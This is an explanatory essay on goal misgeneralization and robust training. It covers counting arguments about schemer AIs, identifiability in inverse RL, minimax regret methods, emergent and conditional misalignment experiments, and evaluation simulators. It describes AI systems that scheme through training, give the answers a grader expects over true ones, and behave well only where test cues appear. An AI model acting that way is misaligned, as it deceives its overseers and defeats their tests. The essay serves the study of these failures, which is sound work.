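Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Brown and Young hope their work will help explain how such sequences of training shape a model's values, but they have not tested their method on language models.

Shah and colleagues found a simple case of ambiguity in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, such as $x+y-3$. The model was supposed to ask for the variables' values before giving the answer. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" Both "ask for any missing values" and "ask at least one question" fit all ten examples. The prompt didn't change the network's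 weights, so the model learned this behavior from its context rather than from training.

Clear cases are harder to find in the training of large models, because outsiders often don't know whether the feedback was correct. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. It might have learned to be informative even when this was harmful, because most questions in its training were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have rewarded harmful answers too. Shah and colleagues therefore count this only as a possible example.

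Brown and Young also cite several papers on unexpected and often worrying behavior in language models after further training, including *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. It exploits faulty feedback, so it isn't goal misgeneralization, but it raises the same question of how a model generalizes from its training.

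If a fitness-seeker and a schemer behave identically in training, the behavioral selection model cannot by itself predict which is more likely. Any prediction then depends on which motivation the network was more likely to develop in the first place.

### Does a large number of bad goals make one likely?

One way to estimate this is to count the goals of each kind that would earn a high reward. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* argues that schemers could have a very wide range of long-term goals and still earn a high reward, since nearly any such goal gives them a reason to behave well in training. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. More of the high-reward goals therefore belong to schemers, so if nothing else favors either kind of AI, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

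In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. Suppose a network trains on 992 of these pairs. A function that gives the right answers for those 992 can give any answers for the other 99,999,008, so almost every function that fits the training data fails on almost all new problems. But the network in the experiment they cite learned to solve new problems.

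Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope support this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but did little better than chance on new examples, while a normally trained network scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle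 depends on how we draw it. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The results of the uniform draw that Krakovna and Kramar assumed likewise depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

The most important objection to Belrose and Pope's count is that it doesn't give simple possibilities more weight. In the discussion of their essay, Steven Byrnes argues that any sensible count would, because a simple specification leaves more details free to vary. If training picked a random string of 30 bits, a rule that takes 10 bits to specify would leave the other 20 free, so about a million strings would contain it. Only 1,024 strings would contain a rule that takes 20 bits. Under this kind of count, networks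 that have learned to add should be common, since the rule for addition is far shorter than a table of 100 million unrelated answers. The comparison with addition is therefore an objection to counts that treat all functions equally, but not to counts that weight them by simplicity.

Byrnes thinks that a weighted count favors unintended goals, because a program that takes its goal from whatever random values it starts with is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. Training would not remove this random goal if the AI were capable enough to scheme, since it could give the right answers in training for the sake of almost any goal. Byrnes agrees that the CoinRun agents could not scheme like this. He also accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for AI doom if we have other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

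The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether training would produce a system that schemes. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Byrnes replies that an argument about powerful AI already assumes a system capable of long-term planning and deception, so the difficulty of learning these abilities is no longer relevant. But a system might be able to deceive without a motive to do so, and his reply does not show that training would provide one.

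Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a goal separate from its behavior. Their example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, both aims are equally good for the frog. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about which aim the frog has. Evolution, in their view, only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. The same would be true of training an AI. This is a reasonable way to think about goals, but it doesn't remove the practical problem, because a frog that snaps at every black dot will go hungry where the dots are not flies, whichever aim we attribute to it.

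The addition example has a similar limit, because a network that can solve new addition problems has generalized to more problems of the same kind. The CoinRun agents did this too. They could handle levels they had never seen, and failed only when the coin moved. Belrose and Pope cite evidence from John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance extremely well, even when the training and test data look fairly different. CoinRun shows that this prediction can fail when a shift separates the intended goal from a proxy.

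The 2% result is better evidence for Belrose and Pope's side. One participant in the discussion points out that a huge number of strange rules would fit the training levels with randomly placed coins, yet the agents learned to go for the coin in new levels too. Training clearly did not choose among these rules at random. But varying the coin's position still doesn't show whether an agent's goal is to get the coin or only to end the episode.

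*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting the possible goals provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works. One commenter replies that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of measuring them. The author responds that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA strings that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs quite easily. We don't yet know whether it is similarly easy to train an AI to have goals compatible with human survival.

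If selection is strong enough, it matters little how common a trait was among the original possibilities. But selection can only act on differences that affect the outcome. Legs help an animal survive in its present environment, whereas a preference about coins in the middle of a level has no effect on an agent that never sees one there. For such preferences, counting goals is a poor substitute for measuring the training method's inductive bias. Shah and colleagues propose testing agents with changes to features that stayed constant in training, and estimating what fraction of these changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

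## Can a rich enough set of environments rule out the wrong goals?

Training levels that always put the coin at the far end cannot separate "touch the coin" from "reach the end", but designers can add levels with the coin elsewhere to tell the two goals apart. They might therefore hope to train the agent in environments varied enough that only the intended goal fits its behavior. Researchers have proved versions of this idea for observers who infer a reward from behavior and for designers who train an agent.

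### Recovering a reward from several environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can choose the environments in which she watches an agent. All the environments have the same states, and the agent's reward depends only on which state it arrives in. The observer can decide where every action leads, and the agent always acts optimally.

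Suppose the states include a pit, a gem and a coin. The observer places the agent in one state and lets it either stay there or move to another. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test many pairs of states, so a few rounds are enough to find the best and worst states, say the coin and the pit. The observer then offers the agent a choice between the gem for certain and a gamble that leads to the coin with probability $p$ and to the pit otherwise. If the pit is worth 0, the coin 1 and the gem 0.6, the agent takes the gem when $p$ is below 0.6 and the gamble when $p$ is above 0.6. By setting $p$ to the midpoint of the remaining range of possible values each time, the observer can measure the gem's value as closely as she likes.

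She can run this search for all the states at once, so the number of environments she needs to find $d$ values to within $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough.

The search cannot determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, but Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities harmless. It also cannot rule out a constant reward, which fits any behavior no matter how many environments the observer uses.

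Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5. When the observer picked each maze to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error after 25 mazes was about 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, the largest error was 0.97 at best and seemed to have stopped falling.

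Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study maximal causal entropy agents, which maximize their return plus a bonus for randomness. They first show what one environment leaves open. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the randomness bonus. For any choice of one number $v(s)$ per state, the reward

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[v(S')\big]$$

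explains the observed policy $\pi$ perfectly. With 100 states, the observer can therefore set 100 numbers however she likes. The difficulty is that an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what comes afterward, and its behavior in one environment doesn't show which.

A second environment can separate these motives. Suppose an agent chooses between a left door and a right door, each leading to a room where it collects a final reward. Let $D$ be how much more it values opening the left door than the right one, and $M$ how much more it values the room behind the left door. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the logarithm of the odds that it chooses left is $D+0.9M$. If it chooses left 7.4 times as often as right, this sum is 2, and many pairs of $D$ and $M$ fit. Now the observer swaps the rooms, and the agent chooses right about 5 times as often as left. This gives her two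 equations:

$$D+0.9M=2,\qquad D-0.9M=-1.6.$$

The solution is $D=0.2$ and $M=2$, so the agent cares mainly about the rooms.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to an added constant, provided they differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. Unlike Amin and Singh, they can also recover the scale of the reward, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward the agent loses by it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and for three environments. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations linking the agent's value functions have rank $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

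Environments that barely differ may meet such a condition and still be of little practical use. If the observer had left the rooms unchanged and compared only discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the two sums would be 2 and 1.98. An error of 0.01 in measuring the second would change her estimate of $M$ from 2 to 1 or 3. Cao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, noting that observers always have to estimate policies from limited data.

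### Why these results do not conflict with the earlier theorem

In Skalse and colleagues' theorem on changed environments, the observer sees only one environment before she has to predict the agent's choices in another. If she also watches the agent after the change, she can distinguish the earlier rewards A and B, because the average for action $a$ is still 1 under reward A but falls to $-7$ under reward B.

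The results also allow different kinds of reward. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the current state and the action, and assume that it is the same in both environments. They note that this loses no generality in a single environment, since we can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. But that average can change when the environment does. Under reward B, the average for action $a$ would be 1 in one environment and $-7$ in the other, so no single number would describe both.

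If the reward can depend freely on the next state, the observer may need more than two environments. Suppose action $a$ has three possible results. Two environments give her only two averages, which cannot determine three unknown rewards, so a third environment could still surprise her. She needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are results, and she learns nothing about a result that never occurs. Amin and Singh avoid much of this problem by giving each state one value, however the agent reaches it. What the observer learns about the coin in one environment then applies in all the others.

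*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a related distinction between predicting behavior in environments already observed and generalizing to new tasks. It notes that most earlier work using several environments aimed only to copy the agent's behavior in them.

### From observing an agent to training one

Designers know which reward they intend, so they can choose environments that test for it directly. Suppose they want the agent to value the pit at 0, the gem at 0.6 and the coin at 1. They train it in one environment where it can take the gem or a 59% chance of the coin, and another where the chance is 61%. In both, the agent ends up in the pit if the gamble fails. An agent that acts optimally for the intended reward takes the gem in the first environment and the gamble in the second. If its own values for the pit, gem and coin are $p$, $g$ and $c$, these choices imply

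$$0.59c+0.41p\;\le\;g\;\le\;0.61c+0.39p.$$

This holds only if the coin is worth at least as much to the agent as the pit. Either all three are worth the same, or the gem's value lies between 59% and 61% of the way from the pit's value to the coin's. Good performance in just two environments almost determines the agent's behavioral objective over these states.

So robustness can sometimes narrow down an agent's goal, and how much it does so depends on whether the environments offer choices that separate the candidate goals. The example makes this easy because it considers only goals that assign one value to each of three known states, and it assumes that the agent learned its task almost perfectly. Real training often falls short of that, and designers may not know which environments would expose a wrong goal.

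### When revealing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are rare. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, levels that distinguish the two goals by a margin $C$ make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The remaining levels do not distinguish the goals at all.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return but in practice stops at a policy that is only close to the best. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may then stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return there (Theorem 1).

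The proof constructs this policy to follow, in each distinguishing level, one of the policies that sacrifice the intended goal for the proxy. In every other level, it pursues the proxy without lowering the intended return. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these are a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, so its average intended return is at most $\alpha$ below the best, which is within the tolerance.

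For example, suppose 1% of CoinRun's training levels have the coin away from the end, the tolerance is 0.02, and an agent that runs to the end loses more than 0.8 in each of these levels. Its average return in training is between 0.008 and 0.01 below the best, so training can accept it. If 90% of deployment levels have the coin elsewhere, the same agent's average return there is at least 0.72 below the best. Training on the average return would be certain to reject this agent only if at least 2.5% of training levels had the coin away from the end, because $0.025\times0.8=0.02$.

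### Training against the worst levels

Minimax regret training scores a policy by its highest regret on any level. In the example, the worst-case regret is above 0.8 for an agent that runs to the end and zero for an agent that always takes the best route to the coin. With a tolerance of 0.02, this training rejects the first agent, no matter how rarely the coin moves in the original training distribution.

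This is DRO with regret as the loss and an ambiguity set that contains every distribution over the available levels. Let $\Theta$ be the set of those levels and $\Delta(\Theta)$ the set of all distributions over them. Theorem 2 states that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any deployment distribution $P$ in $\Delta(\Theta)$. The proof is short:

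$$G^R(\pi;P)\;\le\;\max_{P'\in\Delta(\Theta)}G^R(\pi;P')\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{P'\in\Delta(\Theta)}G^R(\pi';P')+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the deployment distribution cannot be worse than the worst distribution. The second is the condition that training nearly succeeded. The last step holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution over $\Theta$ must nearly minimize worst-case regret.

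In practice, a program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret, and it may miss the worst ones. If the levels it finds always have regret within $\delta$ of the maximum, the guarantee weakens only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\delta$.

Using the lowest return instead of the highest regret would not work. If the set includes a maze where walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets a return of zero there. All policies then have the same worst-case return, so training does not favor one that looks for the cheese. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero for every policy in such a maze. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried adversaries that looked for low returns, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's stored levels under most training distributions. The agents performed badly even in levels where the cheese was in its usual place.

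The guarantee can also weaken when the agent cannot see everything about its level. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5 in these levels. A policy with a worst-case regret of 0.5 is therefore minimax optimal, even if it also has a regret of 0.5 in levels where the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

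### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse is supposed to reach the cheese but may learn to go to a dish that usually holds it. Keys and Chests is modeled on the game in which Langosco and colleagues saw agents collect keys they didn't need. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

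They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared ordinary training on random levels, known as domain randomization, with two forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps changing the training levels.

One of these methods, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), stores up to 4,096 levels and trains the agent only on those. It regularly samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in them and keeps those with the highest estimates. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from those already stored, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

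Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried calculating that return exactly, which was possible in these small games, and estimating it as the highest return any agent had achieved in that level during training.

| Game | When domain randomization mostly avoided the proxy | Results with regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | At a share of about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
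| Cheese on a Dish | From about 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | At a share of about 10% | Succeeded at some lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination and was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least reliable regret-based method. Each method failed below some share. The adversaries usually worked as intended, playing distinguishing levels far more often than the original training distribution did. But when these levels were very rare, the adversary seldom encountered one.

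The failures of domain randomization were goal misgeneralization, not just poor performance. In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, the agents did well in ordinary levels, but when the cheese was elsewhere, they still went to the corner or the dish. Theorem 1 shows only that training may produce such agents, and in these games it did.

Other tests show the thresholds depend on the details of training. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately favored the proxy by giving the agents the dish's position six times in their input and the cheese's position only once. When they gave each position once, all the methods were somewhat robust even at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. So training against the worst levels can partly overcome an inductive bias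 toward the wrong goal.

Longer training also helped a little. With a share of 0.1%, after 200 million steps, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that chased the dish. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should lower the tolerance $\varepsilon$. At still lower shares, domain randomization did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

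The poor result in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimates. An agent is unlikely to open three scarce chests quickly by chance, so the highest return on record may be far below the best possible return. Suppose that the best possible return in a level is 2.8, the agent gets 1.5, and no agent has ever got more than 1.6. The true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary discards a level from which the agent could have learned a lot. ACCEL's copying and editing of levels seems to have made the result worse, because it multiplied levels that the adversary had wrongly rated as useful. Designers of more complex systems would face the same problem, because they usually cannot calculate the best possible return.

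Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a training distribution with no distinguishing levels. ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization, but only when its edits could make such levels available to the adversary, for instance by moving the cheese to a random place. Someone still had to include moving the cheese among the possible edits.

Even the better methods did not produce perfect agents. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training setup in the same maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents generally succeeded in more positions with more advanced methods and higher shares, but some had "blind spots" where they failed to get the cheese.

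### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 2 covers every proxy goal, and designers do not need to identify them. This addresses much of the worry about contrived goals, such as touching the coin only when it is at the end of the level. An agent with that goal has high regret in the same levels as one that always runs to the end, so the adversary does not have to search for each wrong goal separately.

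The guarantee applies only to deployment levels in $\Theta$, so it doesn't cover levels with moved coins if $\Theta$ excludes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they find them, perhaps in a simulator or in environments that another AI model generates.

The reward must also be correct in those levels. This is a demanding requirement because an adversary searches for unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have written the reward badly. If the reward is wrong there, low regret means only that the agent scores well on the faulty reward.

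Finally, training has to come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. The blind spots and the failures in Keys and Chests show that current methods don't always achieve this, even in small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the conclusion covers only behavior within the level set. In Cheese in the Corner, as in CoinRun, reaching the reward ends the episode, so a mouse that only wanted to finish quickly would have zero regret wherever the cheese was. Theorem 2 would guarantee that this mouse gets the cheese in every solvable maze, but not that it wants cheese. A table of memorized moves could also satisfy the guarantee without representing any goal.

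## Can a set of shifts fixed in advance cover goals nobody foresaw?

Training for low worst-case regret can exclude wrong goals that no designer imagined, as long as each goal leads to bad behavior somewhere in the set of levels. But designers still have to foresee the situations, because for any situation they leave out, it is easy to write down a goal that the training cannot exclude.

### A goal that reverses outside the set

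Suppose the designers of CoinRun train an agent with every wall layout, color scheme and coin position that the game allows, but never with flooded levels. Let $\Theta$ be the set of training levels and $R_\theta$ the intended reward in level $\theta$. Now define a second reward:

$$\tilde R_\theta=\begin{cases}R_\theta & \text{if }\theta\in\Theta,\\ -R_\theta & \text{if }\theta\notin\Theta.\end{cases}$$

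An agent that pursues $\tilde R$ perfectly collects the coin in every dry level and avoids it in every flooded one. Its regret is zero in each training level, so no average or worst case over those levels distinguishes it from an agent that always pursues the coin. In a flooded level where the best possible return is 6.1, the $\tilde R$ agent gets 0, the lowest return the game allows.

The construction works only if the agent's choices matter in the omitted level. They would not matter if the water sealed off the coin. The agent must also be able to tell that the level is flooded before it reaches the coin. Otherwise, it would already have collected the coin, as it does on dry land, by the time it noticed the water.

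The designers can exclude this goal by adding flooded levels. But if the larger set still omits levels with a second player, it can't exclude a goal that reverses in those levels. The same problem remains as long as the set leaves out something the agent can recognize.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that a model may act on cues that distinguish tests from other use, and that two candidate models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tests cannot tell the two models apart. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that such a pair exists, and the proof does not need the cues. Cues matter when the same requests appear in tests and in real use, because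 a model then needs some other sign to treat them differently.

### Would training produce such a goal?

One objection is that no actual training would make an agent seek coins on dry land and avoid them in water. The reversed goal needs an extra rule that training never rewards, and agents trained with coins in random places did not adopt such strange rules in new levels. The construction therefore proves only that such a goal is possible. An exact reversal is also the worst case, chosen to keep the proof simple. A real agent in a flooded level might get stuck rather than avoid the coins.

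The reply is weaker where training already leads a network to treat two contexts differently. Language models can learn such distinctions without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment, and one proposed remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy and others.

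In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of these were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, misaligned answers appeared, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% for three questions that they highlight. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations:

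| Model | Misaligned answers in the standard test, at any mix up to 90% insecure code | With a code-like answer format, at 20% insecure code | With a code-like answer format, at 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Nobody trained these models to behave differently on fishing trips, but their training data contained bad behavior in one context and good behavior in others, so learning the distinction helped them fit the data. An agent that receives correct feedback throughout training has no such distinction to fit, so these are not cases of goal misgeneralization. They do show that networks readily make broad behavior depend on context, and that a standard test can miss this. Further training on good examples greatly reduced the bad behavior. After 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure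 code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the code-like format, although this was still ten times its rate in the standard test.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied how correct feedback changes a model that already has conditional tendencies. They first taught a small language model to imitate two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Both characters face the same multiple-choice science questions, each labeled either A or B. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell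 from 40% to zero on B questions.

They repeated the experiment with six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answers questions under a different set of three labels. Training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those labels and zero on the other three.

The explanation that Barzdukas and colleagues propose is that training changed how often the model expressed each policy, without changing the policies themselves. They analyze a mixture

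$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $w_i$ the weight on a fixed policy $\pi_i$. Training adjusts only the weights, which are a softmax of adjustable numbers, and it follows the gradient of the average reward. They prove that the weight on every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller one keeps growing.

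This second result matters for the reversed goal. Suppose a mixture starts with a weight of 50% on a policy that collects coins only in dry levels, 30% on one that collects them everywhere and 20% on one that never does. In dry training levels, the first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. When the third policy's weight has fallen to about 1%, the first has about 78% and the second about 21%. Training with perfect feedback has strengthened the wrong policy because it started with the most weight. If the policy that collects coins everywhere had started at 50%, the same training would have strengthened it instead.

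The outcome therefore depends on what the model was inclined to do before it was rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues built that inclination into their models, which they present as existence proofs that may not resemble natural failures. Their experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces a mixture in which the wrong policy leads.

### Situations that nobody listed

If every omission leaves room for a reversed goal, designers might try to omit nothing. They would have to list every variable, such as the coin's position, the colors and the depth of water. Thirty variables with two values each already give more than a billion combinations. Even with enough computing power to cover all of them, a variable missing from the list would not be varied.

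A list of shifts can be complete in a closed world such as CoinRun, where the code determines everything that can happen and the game's designers could in principle cover it all. For an agent that works in hospitals or on the internet, nobody can show, even in principle, that a list written in advance is complete. Designers can reduce this problem by collecting situations instead of describing them. Records from many real hospitals will vary in ways that nobody thought to name, but anything constant across all the records will still be constant in training.

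The variable that matters may also be one few people would guess. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that unwanted behavior looks like something the user asked for. Their data tended to make GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular answer format. During training, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, most of the models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler, and with it they almost always did. The persona also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. With another harmless instruction, some training runs produced a model that never claimed to be Hitler, and others produced one that did so 90% of the time. A list of triggers compiled from one run could therefore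 be wrong for the next.

Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and they leave cases where this fails, known as ontology mismatch, to future work. This assumption makes the developers' task easier, because if an agent's goal depended on a feature people had no concept of, its developers could not specify which situations to add.

### Feedback that the evaluator cannot give

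Including a situation helps only if the feedback there is correct. Friedl and colleagues study this problem with an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for giving the engineer's answer and 0 otherwise. The developers want the agent to say what it believes about the code. It could instead learn to say what the engineer would say, becoming what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

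Suppose a program contains a subtle flaw. The agent is 95% sure the program is faulty, but it expects the engineer to miss the flaw 90% of the time. On average, answering "correct" earns 0.9 and answering "faulty" earns 0.1, so an agent that maximizes its reward gives the answer it believes is false. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. By their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the feedback is an evaluation simulator.

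Random errors do less harm. If the engineer misjudged one program in ten at random, answering "faulty" would earn $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$, and the honest answer would still be best.

The developers might respond by removing from training every program the engineer could misjudge. The feedback is then perfect, so "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies throughout training, which is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 requires. Their Theorem 5.2 uses the lemma to show that if the evaluator never errs in training but would err under some other shift, a training method that does not favor any of several equally capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator. That agent would approve the subtle flaws the developers most want it to catch.

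So if the developers leave out difficult programs, training cannot separate honesty from simulation, and if they include them with the engineer's labels, training rewards simulation. The theorem for learnable mistakes is the stronger of the two because it shows that the wrong behavior is optimal. The theorem for perfect feedback shows only that training *may* produce that behavior, and whether a network learns honesty or simulation more easily remains an open question.

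Better evaluation can rule out more unintended goals. Developers could plant flaws in working programs, so that they know the right label even when a reviewer would miss the flaw. This would penalize an agent that simulates the reviewer, at least for the kinds of flaw that someone knows how to plant. Giving the evaluator all the agent's information may not be enough. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to an operator, who has all the data but cannot interpret it.

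Developers could often get correct feedback on any one fact by spending more on a longer test or a better instrument. But Friedl and colleagues think developers will probably never be able to observe everything of interest that an agent might report on. Their impossibility result holds in principle as long as feedback depends only on the agent's answers and the evaluator is wrong somewhere outside training.

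### Training that stops short of the best policy

Even if the set of shifts is complete and all the feedback is correct, training finds only approximately optimal policies. Average-case training can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels where it leads to bad behavior are rare enough, and worst-case training can correct the goal only after finding those levels.

A learned goal might reverse at just one combination of the 30 binary variables. A billion randomly drawn levels would have about a 39% chance of missing that combination. An adversary that searches for high regret would not do much better, because the agent behaves perfectly in every neighboring level, leaving no sign of the failure nearby. If the goal instead reversed in all flooded levels, about half of the random levels would expose it, and training would discover it almost immediately.

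If the set of shifts is finite, this obstacle is a practical one, since training could in principle check every shift, though it might take an absurd amount of training. If a variable such as water depth can take infinitely many values, no finite amount of training can check them all. Designers then have to assume that an agent that behaves well at depths of 10 and 11 centimeters also behaves well in between. That is usually sensible, but it depends on how the network generalizes, which the set of shifts does not determine.

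### The price of a larger set

Like the hospital's predictor, an agent can do worse in ordinary conditions when its designers enlarge the ambiguity set. Suppose that some levels end with two closed doors, and the coin is behind the left door 90% of the time. An agent that always opens the left door gets the coin in 90% of these levels. If the set also includes distributions in which the coin is always behind the right door, this agent never gets the coin in the worst case. The policy with the best worst case picks a door at random and gets the coin half the time under every distribution. Designers who choose this policy to protect against a shift that may never happen lower the agent's success in ordinary conditions from 90% to 50%.

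More computing would not recover the loss, because the agent lacks the information it needs. The trade-off is unavoidable for hidden differences like this one. If a sign above the doors showed where the coin was, the agent could succeed in every level, and a larger set would require only more training and perhaps a larger network.

A wrong goal could also depend on the same sign. An agent that cannot distinguish two situations cannot pursue the coin in one and avoid it in the other, and it may have to compromise between them. If the sign lets the agent distinguish them, it does not have to compromise, but good behavior in one situation no longer guarantees good behavior in the other.

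### Deployment comes after training

Designers would like to train on deployment itself, but they have to choose a fixed training set before deployment begins, and some features of that set may distinguish it from deployment. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated world of lava and bridges. The bridges have visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it where guardrails are common and otherwise takes risky shortcuts.

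| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

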